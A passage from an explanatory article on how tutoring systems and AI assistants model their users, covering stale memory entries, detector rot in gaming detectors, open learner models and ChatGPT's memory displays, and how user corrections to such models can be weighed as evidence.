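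Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly in the first condition. When the outdated answer was present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the outdated answer.

These results may exaggerate the problem for personal memories. The test often used a true fact as the old answer and an invented one as its replacement. For example, it first named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then Thomas Kyd. The models may have chosen Beaumarchais because they had learned the correct author in training. Training doesn't teach a model whether a particular user lives in Seattle or Portland.

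Even so, an outdated memory can be worse than none. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) reports a test in which the facts changed. After the change, an agent that only added entries to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

One remedy is to settle the conflict when the new fact arrives. Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMEM, looks for older entries the new fact might affect, including entries on related subjects. It then marks each as active or stale, and if it can't tell what has replaced an unsafe belief, it marks the current value as unknown. GPT-4o mini got 8.7% of the benchmark right without CUPMEM and 68.0% with it. Most of the gain came from direct and misleading questions. On practical questions, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM got only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini, so labelling entries correctly didn't ensure good advice.

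### When the inference grows old

Changes in the link between behaviour and inference are harder to notice, because no single user has to change. Let X be the behaviour that software observes and Y the condition it infers. The probability of seeing both is:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X)

If only P(X) changes, users behave differently on average, but each behaviour still indicates the same thing. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the chance that someone who behaves in a given way has the condition. In the phone example, short messages become more common, which changes P(X). A smaller share of the people who send them are impatient, which is concept drift.

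Levin and colleagues use the term detector rot for the loss of accuracy in a detector that still runs but no longer fits its users or its software. Behaviour detectors are especially prone to it because developers rarely retrain them. Retraining a gaming detector requires people to read and label new logs, whereas developers can refit BKT whenever they like because the tutor marks answers automatically.

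To see how much accuracy such detectors lose, Levin and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 18,737 labelled clips of student activity from 2005 and tested them on 594 clips from 2021. The first was a decision tree, which classifies each clip through a series of yes-or-no questions. The second was a random forest, which combines many such trees, and the third was XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth was a neural network.

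The table gives each classifier's AUC, here its chance of ranking a clip of gaming above one without gaming (0.5 for guessing). For tests within one period, the researchers used students whose clips had not been part of the training data:

| Classifier | Trained and tested on 2005 | Trained and tested on 2021 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.929 | 0.509 |
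| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.921 | 0.333 |
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.716 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.879 | 0.398 |

The random forest and XGBoost were the most accurate within each period, but neither was useful across the 16 years. XGBoost ranked the clips in the wrong order about two times out of three. A developer who tested it only on new students from 2005 would have chosen it over the decision tree and had no warning of this failure.

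The 2021 data contained only 31 clips of gaming, so by a standard approximation the figures in the last column could be off by about 0.1. An error of that size is too small to explain XGBoost's failure, but the decision tree may have lost more accuracy than the table shows.

Changes to the software are one likely cause. In the 2005 data, XGBoost relied heavily on whether the tutor had classified each answer as correct, a known misconception or an unrecognised error. An unrecognised error could be a sign of guessing. Over the years, the developers updated the tutor to recognise more misconceptions, so the same wrong answer could receive a different label in 2021. They also changed the hints and the credit students received after using them.

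When Levin and colleagues trained XGBoost on the 2021 data, it relied more on time and on repeated actions at the same step. A student who makes five quick attempts at one step looks much the same in any version of the software. The decision tree trained on 2005 data used a wider range of evidence, which may have protected it. But students, teachers and lessons also changed over those 16 years, and the study can't separate these causes.

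### How quickly do learner models age?

In two studies, Lee and colleagues looked at models of knowledge over shorter periods. In 2023, they found BKT fairly stable from one school year to the next and concluded that detector rot was much less of a problem for knowledge tracing than for gaming detectors. Sudden changes did more damage. When tested on data from after schools moved online in March 2020, BKT had an AUC of 0.749 if trained on data from that period and 0.727 if trained on earlier data.

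Adding forgetting still helped when the model was trained on data from before March 2020 and tested on data from after, but it helped less. It improved the AUC by 0.015, compared with 0.021 when the training data also came from after March 2020.

The 2025 study covered more kinds of model and the five school years from 2019–20 to 2023–24. Lee and colleagues drew ten samples of 50,000 records from each year, with each record covering one student's work on one assignment. They trained a model on each sample and tested it on data from the same year and every later one. BKT lost about 0.03 AUC over the longest gap, which was four years, while SAKT-E, an attention model that represents each exercise separately, lost about 0.17.

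The researchers also fitted a straight line to each model's results:

| Model | AUC in the training year | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| BKT with forgetting | 0.84 | 0.010 |
| PFA | 0.73 | 0.015 |
| DKT | 0.74 | 0.020 |
| SAKT, by skill | 0.88 | 0.028 |
| SAKT, by exercise | 0.92 | 0.049 |

According to these lines, both attention models start out more accurate than BKT but lose their advantage after about two years. This fits the paper's advice to use deeper models where data are plentiful and developers can refit them every two or three years, and simpler ones where a model has to last longer.

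A model's size doesn't fully explain how quickly it aged. DKT had nearly three times as many adjustable values as the skill-based attention model but lost accuracy more slowly. Lee and colleagues suspect that the attention model aged faster because its attention mechanism can learn connections between distant answers, and those connections may depend on the order in which a particular year's classes covered the material. They didn't test this explanation.

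It also didn't isolate concept drift. The number of students in the data fell from 437,500 in 2020–21 to 50,896 in 2023–24, and the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 66% over the five years. The models may have lost accuracy partly because different students were using the platform, even if the link between practice and knowledge had stayed the same. In either case, developers need to check the old model.

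### A new model reads the old entries

Levin and colleagues tested old detectors on new behaviour. Assistants add a complication that these studies didn't cover. When a company replaces the language model behind an assistant, the new model has to interpret entries that the old one wrote.

Some evidence suggests that models interpret the same text differently. Poikarayil and colleagues gave two models identical statements and instructions, and an outdated statement among them misled one model far more often than the other. Cheng and colleagues had eight models answer questions about users after reading conversations that GPT-4.1 had conducted. Most of the memory scores were within 0.03 of those the models got from their own conversations, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 0.269 to 0.204.

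Neither study replaced the model behind an existing memory, so we can only infer what would happen. Suppose a user kept asking a long-winded model to be brief, and the model stored "Prefers short answers". Its replacement already writes half as much. If the new model follows the entry, it may leave out details the user wants. The user's preference hasn't changed, but the entry described it relative to the old model's habits. "Prefers answers of about 150 words" would be a better guide for the new model.

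Confidence scores have a similar weakness. If the old model was right 80% of the time when it gave a score of 0.6, developers could correct for that, but the correction wouldn't apply to scores from the new model. A memory with entries from both models would contain two scales that look the same, so each entry should record which model wrote it.

Users may also behave differently with a new model. For example, people who trust it more may give shorter instructions, so inferring haste from short instructions may become less accurate. This should affect entries based on a user's explicit statements less than entries inferred from style.

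### Checks on people and on the model

Recording dates is the easiest protection against outdated beliefs, and some facts need two. If a user mentions on 10 September that they moved to Portland on 1 August, the memory should record both when the move happened and when the assistant learned about it. Developers can then tell that a Seattle restaurant recommendation on 20 August came from missing information, while one on 20 September came from ignoring the update.

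Databases have long used such pairs of dates. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) applies them to a coding assistant's memory and uses a fixed rule to decide when a new fact replaces an old one. A rule like this suits facts with one current value, such as a home city. It wouldn't link the broken leg to the commute, because they are different facts, so an assistant would still need a language model to look for indirect effects.

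Developers can also rebuild beliefs from the original evidence, periodically and whenever they replace the model. The new model should read the user's messages without seeing the old entries, so it doesn't just repeat them. If it reaches the same conclusion, the entry can stay. If it doesn't, the assistant can lower its confidence or ask the user. Two models can make the same mistake, so agreement isn't proof. Rebuilding also requires the company to keep the evidence, which some users may want deleted.

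The strongest check is to ask recent users about a sample of entries. Sorting the results by the age of each entry helps to separate changes in people from changes in the inference. In this invented example, the company runs the same check twice:

| Date of check | New entries that are correct | Year-old entries that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 90% | 70% |
| June 2027 | 80% | 70% |

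Of the entries written in June 2026, 90% were correct at the time and 70% were correct a year later, mostly because people had changed. Entries written in June 2027 have had no time to become outdated, but only 80% are correct. Unless the company has gained a different kind of user, its method of inference has become less accurate, and shortening the entries' half-lives won't fix that.

These tests need many labeled examples. To reduce the uncertainty in the decision tree's 2021 result from about 0.1 to 0.03, Levin and colleagues would have needed roughly 12 times as many examples of gaming. Since gaming appeared in about 5% of clips, they would have had to label about 7,000 clips. Checking for rare conditions such as distress would take at least as much labeling.

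Lee and colleagues' interval of two or three years is probably too long for assistants, because companies replace their models and memory systems more often than that. Developers would need to repeat the checks with each replacement.

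## What should users be shown, and does seeing it help them?

A company has to show users part of its model of them to check whether old entries are still true. Some tutoring systems have shown students their learner models for decades, but mainly because researchers hoped that seeing the software's estimates would make students think harder about what they knew and choose better what to practise. Researchers call a learner model that students can see and understand an open learner model. Seeing the model seems to help some students, often the weaker ones, but the evidence is more limited than the number of such systems would suggest.

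### Bars, maps, misconceptions and peers

The simplest display is a skill meter, a bar or circle for each skill, as in MATHia's skillometer. *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* (Mitrovic and Martin, 2007) describes two database tutors whose meters summarise much more detailed models. SQL-Tutor shows the meters on request and when the student chooses a new problem. KERMIT always shows a summary and gives more detail on request.

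A concept map shows how topics connect, often using colour or size to indicate how well the student knows each one. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Multiple Open Student Models in EER-Tutor* (Duan, Mitrovic and Churcher, 2010) compared two groups of students. One group had skill meters, and the other could also see the model as a list of concepts, a hierarchy or a map. The paper reports that seeing the model helps students learn, but both groups could see it, so comparing them only tests whether the extra displays help.

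Other displays state in words what the student seems to have misunderstood. Bull's *Open Learner Models* describes OLMlets, which shows students their level of knowledge, difficulties and misconceptions. For the student who multiplied ½ by ⅕ and got 1, such a display might read, "You may be keeping the same denominator when you multiply, which is correct only for addition." The student can act on that at once, whereas a half-empty bar for fractions only indicates that something is wrong. However, the system can only describe mistakes that its designers anticipated.

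A display can also show how other people are doing. *Open Social Student Modeling for Personalized Learning* (Brusilovsky, 2017) describes systems in which students explore each other's models or a combined model of the class. A display can also compare a student with an expert, or with what the teacher recommends knowing.

Showing more of the model usually makes it harder to understand. *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models* (Tanimoto, 2005) describes this as a conflict between comprehensiveness and comprehensibility, and *Fine-Grained Open Learner Models* (Guerra-Hollstein, Barria-Pineda et al., 2017) discusses a similar trade-off between complexity and support. A word cloud, for example, makes a student's strongest and weakest topics easy to spot, but the ones in between are easy to miss because they appear in small type.

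### What is the display for?

Susan Bull and Judy Kay developed a framework called SMILI, short for Student Models that Invite the Learner In, for describing and comparing open learner models. Among other things, it asks:

- **What is shown?** The display may cover all or part of the model, and may include its uncertainty, its past states and the evidence behind it.
- **How is it presented?** A picture or sentence may follow the underlying model closely or simplify it.
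- **Who can see it, and who controls access?** Besides the student, this could include teachers, parents and classmates.
- **What is it for?** Purposes include planning, reflection, assessment, finding errors in the model, and giving people access to their own data.

The reason for showing students a learner model affects how much of it they should see. Bull and Kay thought part of the model was enough to help students reflect or plan. They thought access to the whole model was important for respecting people's right to their data, giving them control over it and encouraging trust.

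One display may not serve every purpose. In the worked example of BKT, a wrong answer after two right ones lowered the estimate of the student's knowledge from 0.92 to 0.63. A shorter bar is enough for a student who wants to know what to practise next, but one who thinks the drop is unfair needs to see the three answers and how much the mistake counted.

*Open learner models and learning analytics dashboards* (Bodily, Kay and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 107 open learner models. About 81% let students interact with the display in some way, but only 39% let them contribute to the model. Just over half compared the student with classmates or a course standard.

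Researchers had evaluated three quarters of these systems, but Bodily and colleagues counted usability tests and opinion surveys as evaluations, not just randomised experiments. Only 39% had been tried in a real class as part of normal coursework. We therefore can't tell from the review how many of the 107 systems helped students learn.

### Does it improve learning?

Mitrovic and Martin found that, among less able students, those who could see their learner models performed significantly better than those who couldn't. An earlier experiment with SQL-Tutor showed the same pattern, with no significant difference in test scores across all students. A benefit for one subgroup is weaker evidence than a benefit for everyone, because researchers who examine several subgroups may find a difference by chance. But this one is plausible, because stronger students tend to judge their own knowledge better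 and so have less to learn from the display.

Long and Aleven (2013), in *Supporting Students’ Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, tested a display designed to make students reflect. They randomly assigned 62 seventh-grade students to four groups, all of which used the same equation tutor for five lessons. Two groups had the display. One group with the display and one without it could choose the difficulty of the next problem.

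After each problem, students with the display went through these steps:

1. They rated how well they could solve equations of that type.
2. They said whether they had mastered the skills involved and picked their weakest one.
3. They clicked a button to see their skill bars, which then moved to their new positions.

The order mattered because students had to commit to a judgement before they saw the software's. The moving bars then served as feedback on that judgement.

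The analysis covered the 56 students who finished. Those with the display scored higher on the final test (p = 0.031), a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. The difference came from true-or-false questions about concepts. Scores on solving equations, the skill students mainly practised with the tutor, did not differ significantly.

The students with the display had also started with somewhat higher scores on the conceptual questions. Averaging the paper's group means gives:

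| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the display | 48% | 53% |
| Without the display | 41% | 41% |

About half of the final gap between the groups existed before anyone used the tutor, although the initial differences were not statistically significant. In a later report on this experiment and a larger one, the researchers analysed learning gains and still found an advantage in the smaller experiment.

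The larger experiment brought the total to 302 students. This time the display had no significant effect on its own, but students learned more with it when they also shared control over which problems to do, perhaps because they could then act on what they saw. But the first experiment found no such interaction, so this explanation needs another test.

The two experiments also can't separate the effect of seeing the bars from the effect of stopping to think before seeing them. Giving one group the questions without the bars would help. Long and Aleven's *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* describes an experiment by Arroyo and colleagues in which students learned more when they saw simple statistics on their recent performance together with advice about how to study. The advice had no effect without the statistics, so the information about the student seems to have mattered, at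 least in that case.

Reviews of later research don't settle the question. *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 studies and concluded that open learner models consistently showed potential to strengthen students' self-awareness, motivation and autonomy. But the review grouped findings by theme and didn't combine the numerical results, so it can't give an average effect. It also included dashboards of student activity, which don't necessarily show a learner model, and courses that made other changes alongside the display.

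Individual studies of dashboards have had mixed results. In two experiments, Fleur and colleagues found that a dashboard raised achievement and extrinsic motivation, such as wanting a good mark, but had no significant effect on intrinsic motivation or on how students monitored their own thinking. Valle and colleagues found no effect on learning in an online statistics course.

Some positive results may partly reflect which students chose to look. Reid and Drysdale found that engineering students who used a dashboard completed their tasks better than students who didn't, but keen students may be more likely to open one. In a geology course that Alam and colleagues studied, students with a dashboard averaged about 13 points out of 100 more than students without one. Among those who used it, using it more often was not significantly related to their marks. Looking once may be enough to help,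 or the students with the dashboard may have differed in other ways.

Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2023) reach a more cautious conclusion about dashboards. Their review of 38 studies, *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype*, describes the evidence about effects on learning outcomes as limited. Most studies test whether a dashboard is easy to use, according to a presentation of the same work by SoLAR (2025), a society for research on learning data. A dashboard that students find clear and pleasant may still not help them learn.

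### Do students judge themselves better?

A display could improve students' judgement of what they know even if it didn't raise their marks. To measure this judgement, Long and Aleven asked students before each equation how confident they were of solving it. They scored the students' confidence in the same way as the Brier score for GUM's propositions, so lower is better. A student who is 63% confident and then answers correctly scores 0.14 on that question.

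The groups did not differ significantly on this measure. This result fits poorly with the theory behind the display, which is that students learn more because they judge themselves more accurately. The prompts may have helped in another way, for example by making students review their mistakes.

Other studies did find an improvement. *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance* (Somyürek and Brusilovsky, 2015) followed graduate students through 11 weeks of a database course. Self-assessment improved whether students saw only their own model or also saw other students' progress. According to the review by Robles Mucho and colleagues, Al-Shanfari and colleagues showed programming students how closely their confidence matched the system's estimates. Low-achieving students benefited most, and their performance also improved.

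The comparison may also just persuade students to adopt the system's estimate. Chou and Zou found that 75% of students in a programming course overestimated their mastery and that 66% changed their self-assessment after seeing the model. Those students understood themselves better only if the model was right. In the Lisp studies, BKT overestimated how well students would do on a test, so a student who trusted a full bar might have stopped practising too soon. A test outside the tutor would show whether students had become more accurate about their own mastery or only more likely to agree with the software.

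Students can look at a display of their skills for years without learning much about themselves from it. In their 2011 survey, Long and Aleven questioned 47 high-school students who had used Cognitive Tutor for at least three years. Most looked at their skill bars after every problem. For each of 35 students, the researchers chose one skill that the tutor estimated above 0.6 and one that it estimated below 0.4, then asked the students to rate themselves on both from 1 to 7 without looking at the bars. The average rating was 4.97 for the high skill and 5.16 for the low one, a difference that could be due to chance.

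Long and Aleven assumed that the tutor's estimates were accurate and suggested that the students were misjudging themselves. The students may also not have recognised the skills by name, in which case they had no good basis for disagreeing with the bars that showed the estimates. Only about a quarter gave an example of a problem that used the skill, and their teacher found some of the names confusing too.

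### Trust is not the same as understanding

About half of the 47 students surveyed thought the bars accurately described what they knew, about a third thought the bars didn't, and 30 sometimes disagreed with them. Yet interviews with five students suggested that they relied on the bars to decide what they had learned. Their teacher thought most students were "just concerned with getting their bars yellow" and didn't stop to reflect.

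A display should make people trust an estimate more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A rise in average trust doesn't show that this has happened. To test this, researchers could include some deliberately wrong estimates in a study and record how often students notice them. If the display raised trust but students accepted wrong estimates as readily as right ones, it would have made them rely more on the software without helping them judge it.

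Students may also improve what the display measures without improving anything else. Walonoski and Heffernan showed students a graph of their actions that made gaming the system easy to see. Gaming fell, but Long and Aleven report that students didn't learn significantly more. Gaming may have fallen because students reflected on what they were doing, or because other people could see the graph.

### Low scores and comparison with classmates

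A low score might help a weak student find what to practise, or it might convince them that they are bad at the subject. One student in the interviews said of the bars, "If it goes down, you get mad", but a rising bar made them want to work better. Less able students gained most from SQL-Tutor's meters, which suggests that low scores don't generally discourage weak students. That gain is an average, though, so some students may still have lost confidence.

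The evidence about anxiety is also mixed. In one study by Valle and colleagues, a dashboard that predicted students' results reduced their anxiety about interpreting statistics. In another, the researchers added messages about why statistics was worth learning. Anxiety about calculations fell, but already anxious students may have become more anxious about the value of the subject.

Lowering estimates as they age could also discourage students. A bar that was nearly full before the summer could be much lower when the student returns, even though they have made no mistakes. A label such as "not practised since June" would explain the drop, and the tutor could offer a quick check rather than present the drop as a failure.

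Comparing students with their classmates gives them a standard for judging a number that otherwise means little. Interviews by de Vreugd and colleagues in 2023 suggested that students reflected aloud most when a dashboard compared them with their peers. But students who were given a standard also made less use of other external standards. In a 2025 study by the same group, peer comparison had no significant effect.

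Comparison can also hide progress. Suppose a student's average estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.70 over a term while the class average rises from 0.60 to 0.85. A display of the student's own history shows a gain of 0.20, while a display comparing the student with the class shows a drop from 0.10 to 0.15 below the class average. Both displays are accurate, but the student may find only the first encouraging. If a display compares students with the class median, about half of them will always be below it, however much they have all learned.

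These studies provide little direct evidence about which students are worse off when they compare themselves with classmates, partly because the average effect could be zero even if some students benefited and others lost confidence. Until researchers report results separately for strong and weak students, it would be safer to show students their own progress first and let them choose whether to see the class's progress.

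### What ChatGPT shows and leaves out

ChatGPT has two displays that resemble an open learner model: its memory summary, and the list called Sources that appears below some answers. SMILI's questions show how they differ from MATHia's skillometer:

| Question | MATHia's skillometer | ChatGPT's memory summary | ChatGPT's Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shown? | Estimates for the skills in one workspace | Highlights of what ChatGPT may use | Chats, memories, files or emails behind one answer |
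| How close is it to what the software uses? | Close: each circle follows a BKT estimate | A high-level account that may omit details | A list that may omit some factors |
| Who is it for? | The student | The user | The user, but not people who open a shared link |
| What is it for? | Following progress | Reviewing and correcting memory | Seeing why an answer was personalised |

In the loop from observation to answer, the summary shows part of the memory mₜ, and Sources shows part of rₜ, the information retrieved for one answer. A user needs both views to trace a mistake. The summary may reveal a wrong entry about quiet restaurants before it does any harm, but Sources is more likely to help if the entry is right and the assistant used it for a colleague's itinerary.

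OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. These omissions keep the summary short but limit how many errors a user can find. In the records that Dash and colleagues studied, a user with 32 entries would have had about three with weak or no support. If a summary covered half of those entries, chosen without regard to accuracy, a user who checked every line would find only one or two of the three.

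Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. The reply is another account written by a language model, so it too may leave something out, even if it is long and fluent.

Some effects of memory are hard to notice in an answer. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may use details such as the user's location or diet when it writes a web search. A vegetarian who asks for the best restaurants in a city might get a list without steakhouses. The list could look like a general recommendation unless the user knew that memory had shaped the search.

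Developers could check how complete Sources is by having the assistant answer the same question repeatedly with one piece of information removed. If the recommendations change when a booking email is removed, Sources should have listed that email. An unchanged answer is less conclusive. If removing a chat has no effect, the chat may have been irrelevant, or another source may have contained the same fact.

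### A faithful view or a readable account?

A faithful view reproduces what the software uses, while a readable account explains it in a form the user can follow and usually has to simplify. MATHia can come close to both because its model of a workspace may contain only five numbers. A faithful view of a deep knowledge tracing model would be a long list of numbers with no clear meaning, and a readable account would need a second model to interpret them. ChatGPT's memory is easier to read because much of it is text, but there may be far too much to show on one page.

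Which one people need depends on what they want to do:

- **To learn,** a student mainly needs a readable account that leads to something they can practise. Leaving out minor skills does little harm.
- **To decide how far to trust the system,** a user needs to know how sure it is and what the display leaves out. A polished summary can make a guess look like a fact.
- **To find errors,** a user needs to be able to reach every belief that could affect an answer, along with the evidence for it.

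One page can't do all of this well, so an assistant could start with a short summary, then let the user search the full list of entries and open the evidence behind any of them. For the traveller, the first page might contain "Prefers quiet restaurants", and opening that line would show the statement in February and the four bookings. Most users would probably never look that far, but those who had received a strange recommendation could find out why.

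### Beliefs that were never written down

The memory summary and Sources cover information that ChatGPT has stored or retrieved. A language model can also infer things about a user during a conversation without storing them. For example, a question about a student loan may lead it to treat the user as young. Deleting memory entries would not prevent this, because the model could make the same inference from the next question.

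In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard to show such inferences. As a language model processes a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it generates its reply. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from these numbers. For an attribute with two values, a probe of this kind has the form:

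P(attribute) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The dashboard showed the estimates beside the chat and updated them as the conversation continued. In a small study, people liked being able to see them, and some used them to notice biased answers.

A probe can show that the activations contain information about age, but the model may not be using it. Chen and colleagues therefore also let users change an attribute, which altered the activations and could change the replies. If switching the age estimate from "young" to "old" changes the pension advice, the model probably uses that estimate when giving the advice. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the switch may also alter other information in the activations.

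When a dashboard of this kind is wrong about a user, the user can't tell whether the model or the probe has failed, a problem that a list of memory entries doesn't have. If the dashboard shows an 80% chance that a user with a degree never went to university, either the model represents the user wrongly or the probe has misread the model. Developers would also have to train and test new probes whenever they replaced the language model, because the new model's activations wouldn't mean the same thing.

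## How should a user's correction be weighed and carried through?

Once people can see a system's model of them, some will disagree with it. Tutoring researchers have studied how much a student's objection should count against the system's evidence, and found that students often correct their models badly or never look at them. Assistants add a problem that tutoring systems rarely had. The same fact about a user may be in a memory entry, several old chats and an email, and a correction has to reach all of them.

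### From viewing to editing

Designers of open learner models have given students very different amounts of control:

| Control | What the student can do | Who decides a dispute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| View only | Look at the model | The system | MATHia's skillometer |
| Add evidence | Supply information that the system combines with its own | The system | Next-TELL |
| Persuade | Ask for a test | The system, from the test result | EER-Tutor |
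| Negotiate | Challenge a belief, explain, propose a compromise | Neither side | Mr Collins |
| Edit | Change the model directly | The student | Flexi-OLM |

EER-Tutor teaches database design. A student who thinks a skill meter is too low clicks on the concept and gets a question about it. The estimate changes only if the student's answers support the claim. Eleven university students who tried this liked having to persuade the system, partly because it was a change from the usual exercises.

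*Supporting Learning with Open Learner Models* (Bull, 2004) reports a survey in which 44 university students said which kinds of learner model they would want and could choose several. Half wanted one they could edit, 39% one they could only view, and 34% one they could negotiate, with another 48% undecided about negotiation. The students were taking courses on educational technology and answered after a lecture on the subject, so other students might be less interested. Their answers also don't show which kind of control leads to a more accurate model.

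### Mr Collins kept both opinions

*Mr Collins* (Bull, Pain and Brna, 1995) describes a learner model that the student and the software build together. The student is learning where to put object pronouns in European Portuguese. In the Portuguese for "I would sell it", for example, the pronoun goes in the middle of the verb.

For each rule, Mr Collins stored its own estimate of the student's knowledge and, separately, the student's confidence. When the two differed, either the system or the student could start a discussion, and both could challenge a belief, offer evidence, ask for an explanation, agree, disagree or suggest a compromise. A student might explain a low estimate by choosing "I have forgotten" or "I have read" from a menu. If they still disagreed at the end, the model kept both values.

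Keeping both the software's estimate and the student's confidence preserves information that an average would lose. If the estimate is 0.4 and the confidence is 0.9, the average is 0.65, the same as if both were 0.65. In the first case the tutor should find out who is right, and in the second it should just offer more practice. Repeated gaps are also evidence about the student's self-assessment. *Collaborative Student Modelling in Foreign Language Learning* (Bull, 1997) reports that Mr Collins encouraged students whose confidence repeatedly conflicted with its estimates to compare their answers with the correct rules.

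Nine students took part in a study of the negotiation. They challenged the model when they disagreed with it, and most were happy for the software to challenge them in return. This shows that students will argue with a learner model, but not that their arguing made the model more accurate.

### CALMsystem and the trouble with agreement

Kerly, Ellis and Bull, in *CALMsystem*, replaced the menus with a chatbot, so that students could discuss their learner model in ordinary language. CALMsystem updates its score for a topic after each answer:

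new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × x

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets how much the latest answer counts. The display divides the scale from 0 to 1 into four equal levels: low, moderate, good and high. With an α of 0.3, two right answers in a row would raise a score from 0.20 to 0.44 and then to 0.61, moving the displayed level from low to good.

In one exchange, a child claimed moderate confidence about evaporation, but the chatbot rated the child's knowledge as low and explained that three of four answers had been wrong. The child asked for more questions and got two right. The chatbot then raised its estimate to good, and the child chose "good" too.

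Kerly and Bull (2008), in *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models*, tested the system with 25 children aged 10 and 11, who used it for two hours in total. All the children could see the system's beliefs and their own, and could change their own. One group could also discuss the beliefs with the chatbot. On average, children disagreed with the system on 3.9 of the six science topics at the start and 1.5 at the end.

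| Average per child | Viewing only | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of disputed topics | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Fall in the total gap between the two scores | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Questions answered | 51 | 35 |

The self-assessments of every child who used the chatbot moved closer to the system's estimates, while those of some other children moved further away. Kerly and Bull describe this as more accurate self-assessment, but they measured agreement with the system. When the chatbot raised a dispute, the first option it offered was "change your belief so that you agree with me". A child who gave in to a wrong estimate would have counted as having improved. The system also had fewer answers from the children who used the chatbot on which to base its estimates. A separate test at the end could have shown whether these children had become better at assessing themselves or had just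 been persuaded to agree.

### What students do when they can edit freely

Britland's *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model* describes a study in which 20 students at the University of Birmingham answered questions on six topics in the programming language C. The software then showed them statements of the form "You believe X", each with a five-point scale from "believe" to "not believe". Students could move any answer on the scale. Britland had planted two errors without telling them. One statement attributed a misconception to a student who had answered correctly, and another credited the student with knowledge their answers had shown they lacked.

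Fifteen of the 20 students at least partly corrected the misconception wrongly attributed to them, and eight moved it all the way to the other end of the scale. None of the students corrected the knowledge wrongly attributed to them.

Vanity could explain this, since 15 students made edits that made them look stronger overall. Their answers showed knowledge of 2.2 topics on average, while their edited models showed 3.9. The students may also have misread the task. "You believe X" refers to what a student thought when answering the questions, but a student who sees a true statement about C may simply agree with it. Most students had also opened the explanations beside the statements, so some may have learned the right answer just before editing. Their edits would then accurately describe what they now believed.

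The 15 successful corrections are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem, because students also edited out misconceptions that their answers had really revealed. A student who rejects every unflattering statement will reject the false ones without needing to know which they are.

### Most people don't look

Corrections can only improve a model if people make them. Judy Kay's group at the University of Sydney built a series of web-based tutors that used each student's answers to a few questions about goals and interests to choose which passages to show. In a trial of the first version, 113 students registered. According to *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, 29% of them explored how the pages adapted, and 27% of that group, or about nine students, checked what the tutor had included or left out.

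The researchers redesigned the explanations twice. In Tutor3, a link at the bottom of each adapted page, "How was this page adapted to you?", led to a copy of the page with included passages in green and excluded ones in red. Five people tested it by playing a fictional student named Fred, so the researchers knew exactly what each of them should see.

All five participants understood that Fred's answers controlled the content, and four were able to change the page by changing an answer. But only one found the link to the explanation unaided. Three needed help, and a browser fault opened the explanation for the other. Early in the test, some doubted that they could influence the adaptation, although a message at the top of the screen said they could. Five people are too few to estimate how common these problems are. However, their worksheet told them to look for the adaptation, and ordinary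 users have no such prompt.

### A correction as evidence

One way to allow for unreliable corrections is to treat them like any other evidence. Suppose a tutor gives a probability of 0.8 to the belief that a student can't yet add fractions, and the student denies it. Suppose also that students are four times as likely to deny such a belief when it is false as when it is true. The odds that the belief is true start at 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the denial divides them by 4:

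4 × ¼ = 1

Odds of 1 mean a probability of 0.5, so the tutor should treat the question as open and set a problem. With the guess and slip rates used earlier, 0.2 and 0.1, and leaving out the learning step, two right answers would raise the chance that the student can add fractions from 0.5 to 0.95. Without the denial, reaching 0.95 would have taken three right answers, so the denial raises the odds nearly as much as one right answer does. If the student was bluffing, one wrong answer would lower the chance to 0.11, so a false claim would soon be corrected.

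The levels of control in the first table differ in how much weight they give a student's word. A view-only system gives it none, and an editable one lets it override all other evidence. A tutor's developers could find the right weight by letting students dispute estimates, testing them afterwards, and counting how often the students were right. They would probably need separate counts for different kinds of claim. If students dispute estimates of weakness much more readily than estimates of strength, as Britland's did, then "I don't really understand this" should change an estimate more than "I know this already".

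Repeating a denial shouldn't add much evidence. If the tutor divided the odds by 4 each time, a student could lower its belief from 0.8 to 0.06 by making the same denial three times, without solving any problems.

Silence is also weak evidence that an entry is right, even if the entry has been on a user's memory page for a year. All 20 of Britland's students left the false knowledge statement alone, so their failure to object was no reason to think it was true. Suppose an assistant's users object to 10% of wrong entries and 1% of right ones. An objection would then lower the assistant's confidence in an entry from 0.8 to 0.29, but silence would raise it only to 0.81.

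### Which beliefs should yield at once?

Gradual updating suits beliefs about skill because a test can show whether they are right. It can also suit an assistant's estimate of what a user understands, though adults who ask for help with a spreadsheet haven't agreed to be tested. If a user says they know regression, the assistant can pitch its explanation at that level but remain somewhat unsure, and revise its estimate if the user's next question reveals a basic misunderstanding.

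Preferences are different, even when the evidence contradicts the user. In the earlier restaurant example, the user said they preferred quiet places, but most of their bookings suggested otherwise. People sometimes want help changing their behavior, like someone who has always ordered wine and now wants to stop. An assistant that relied on their past choices instead of their request would be working against them.

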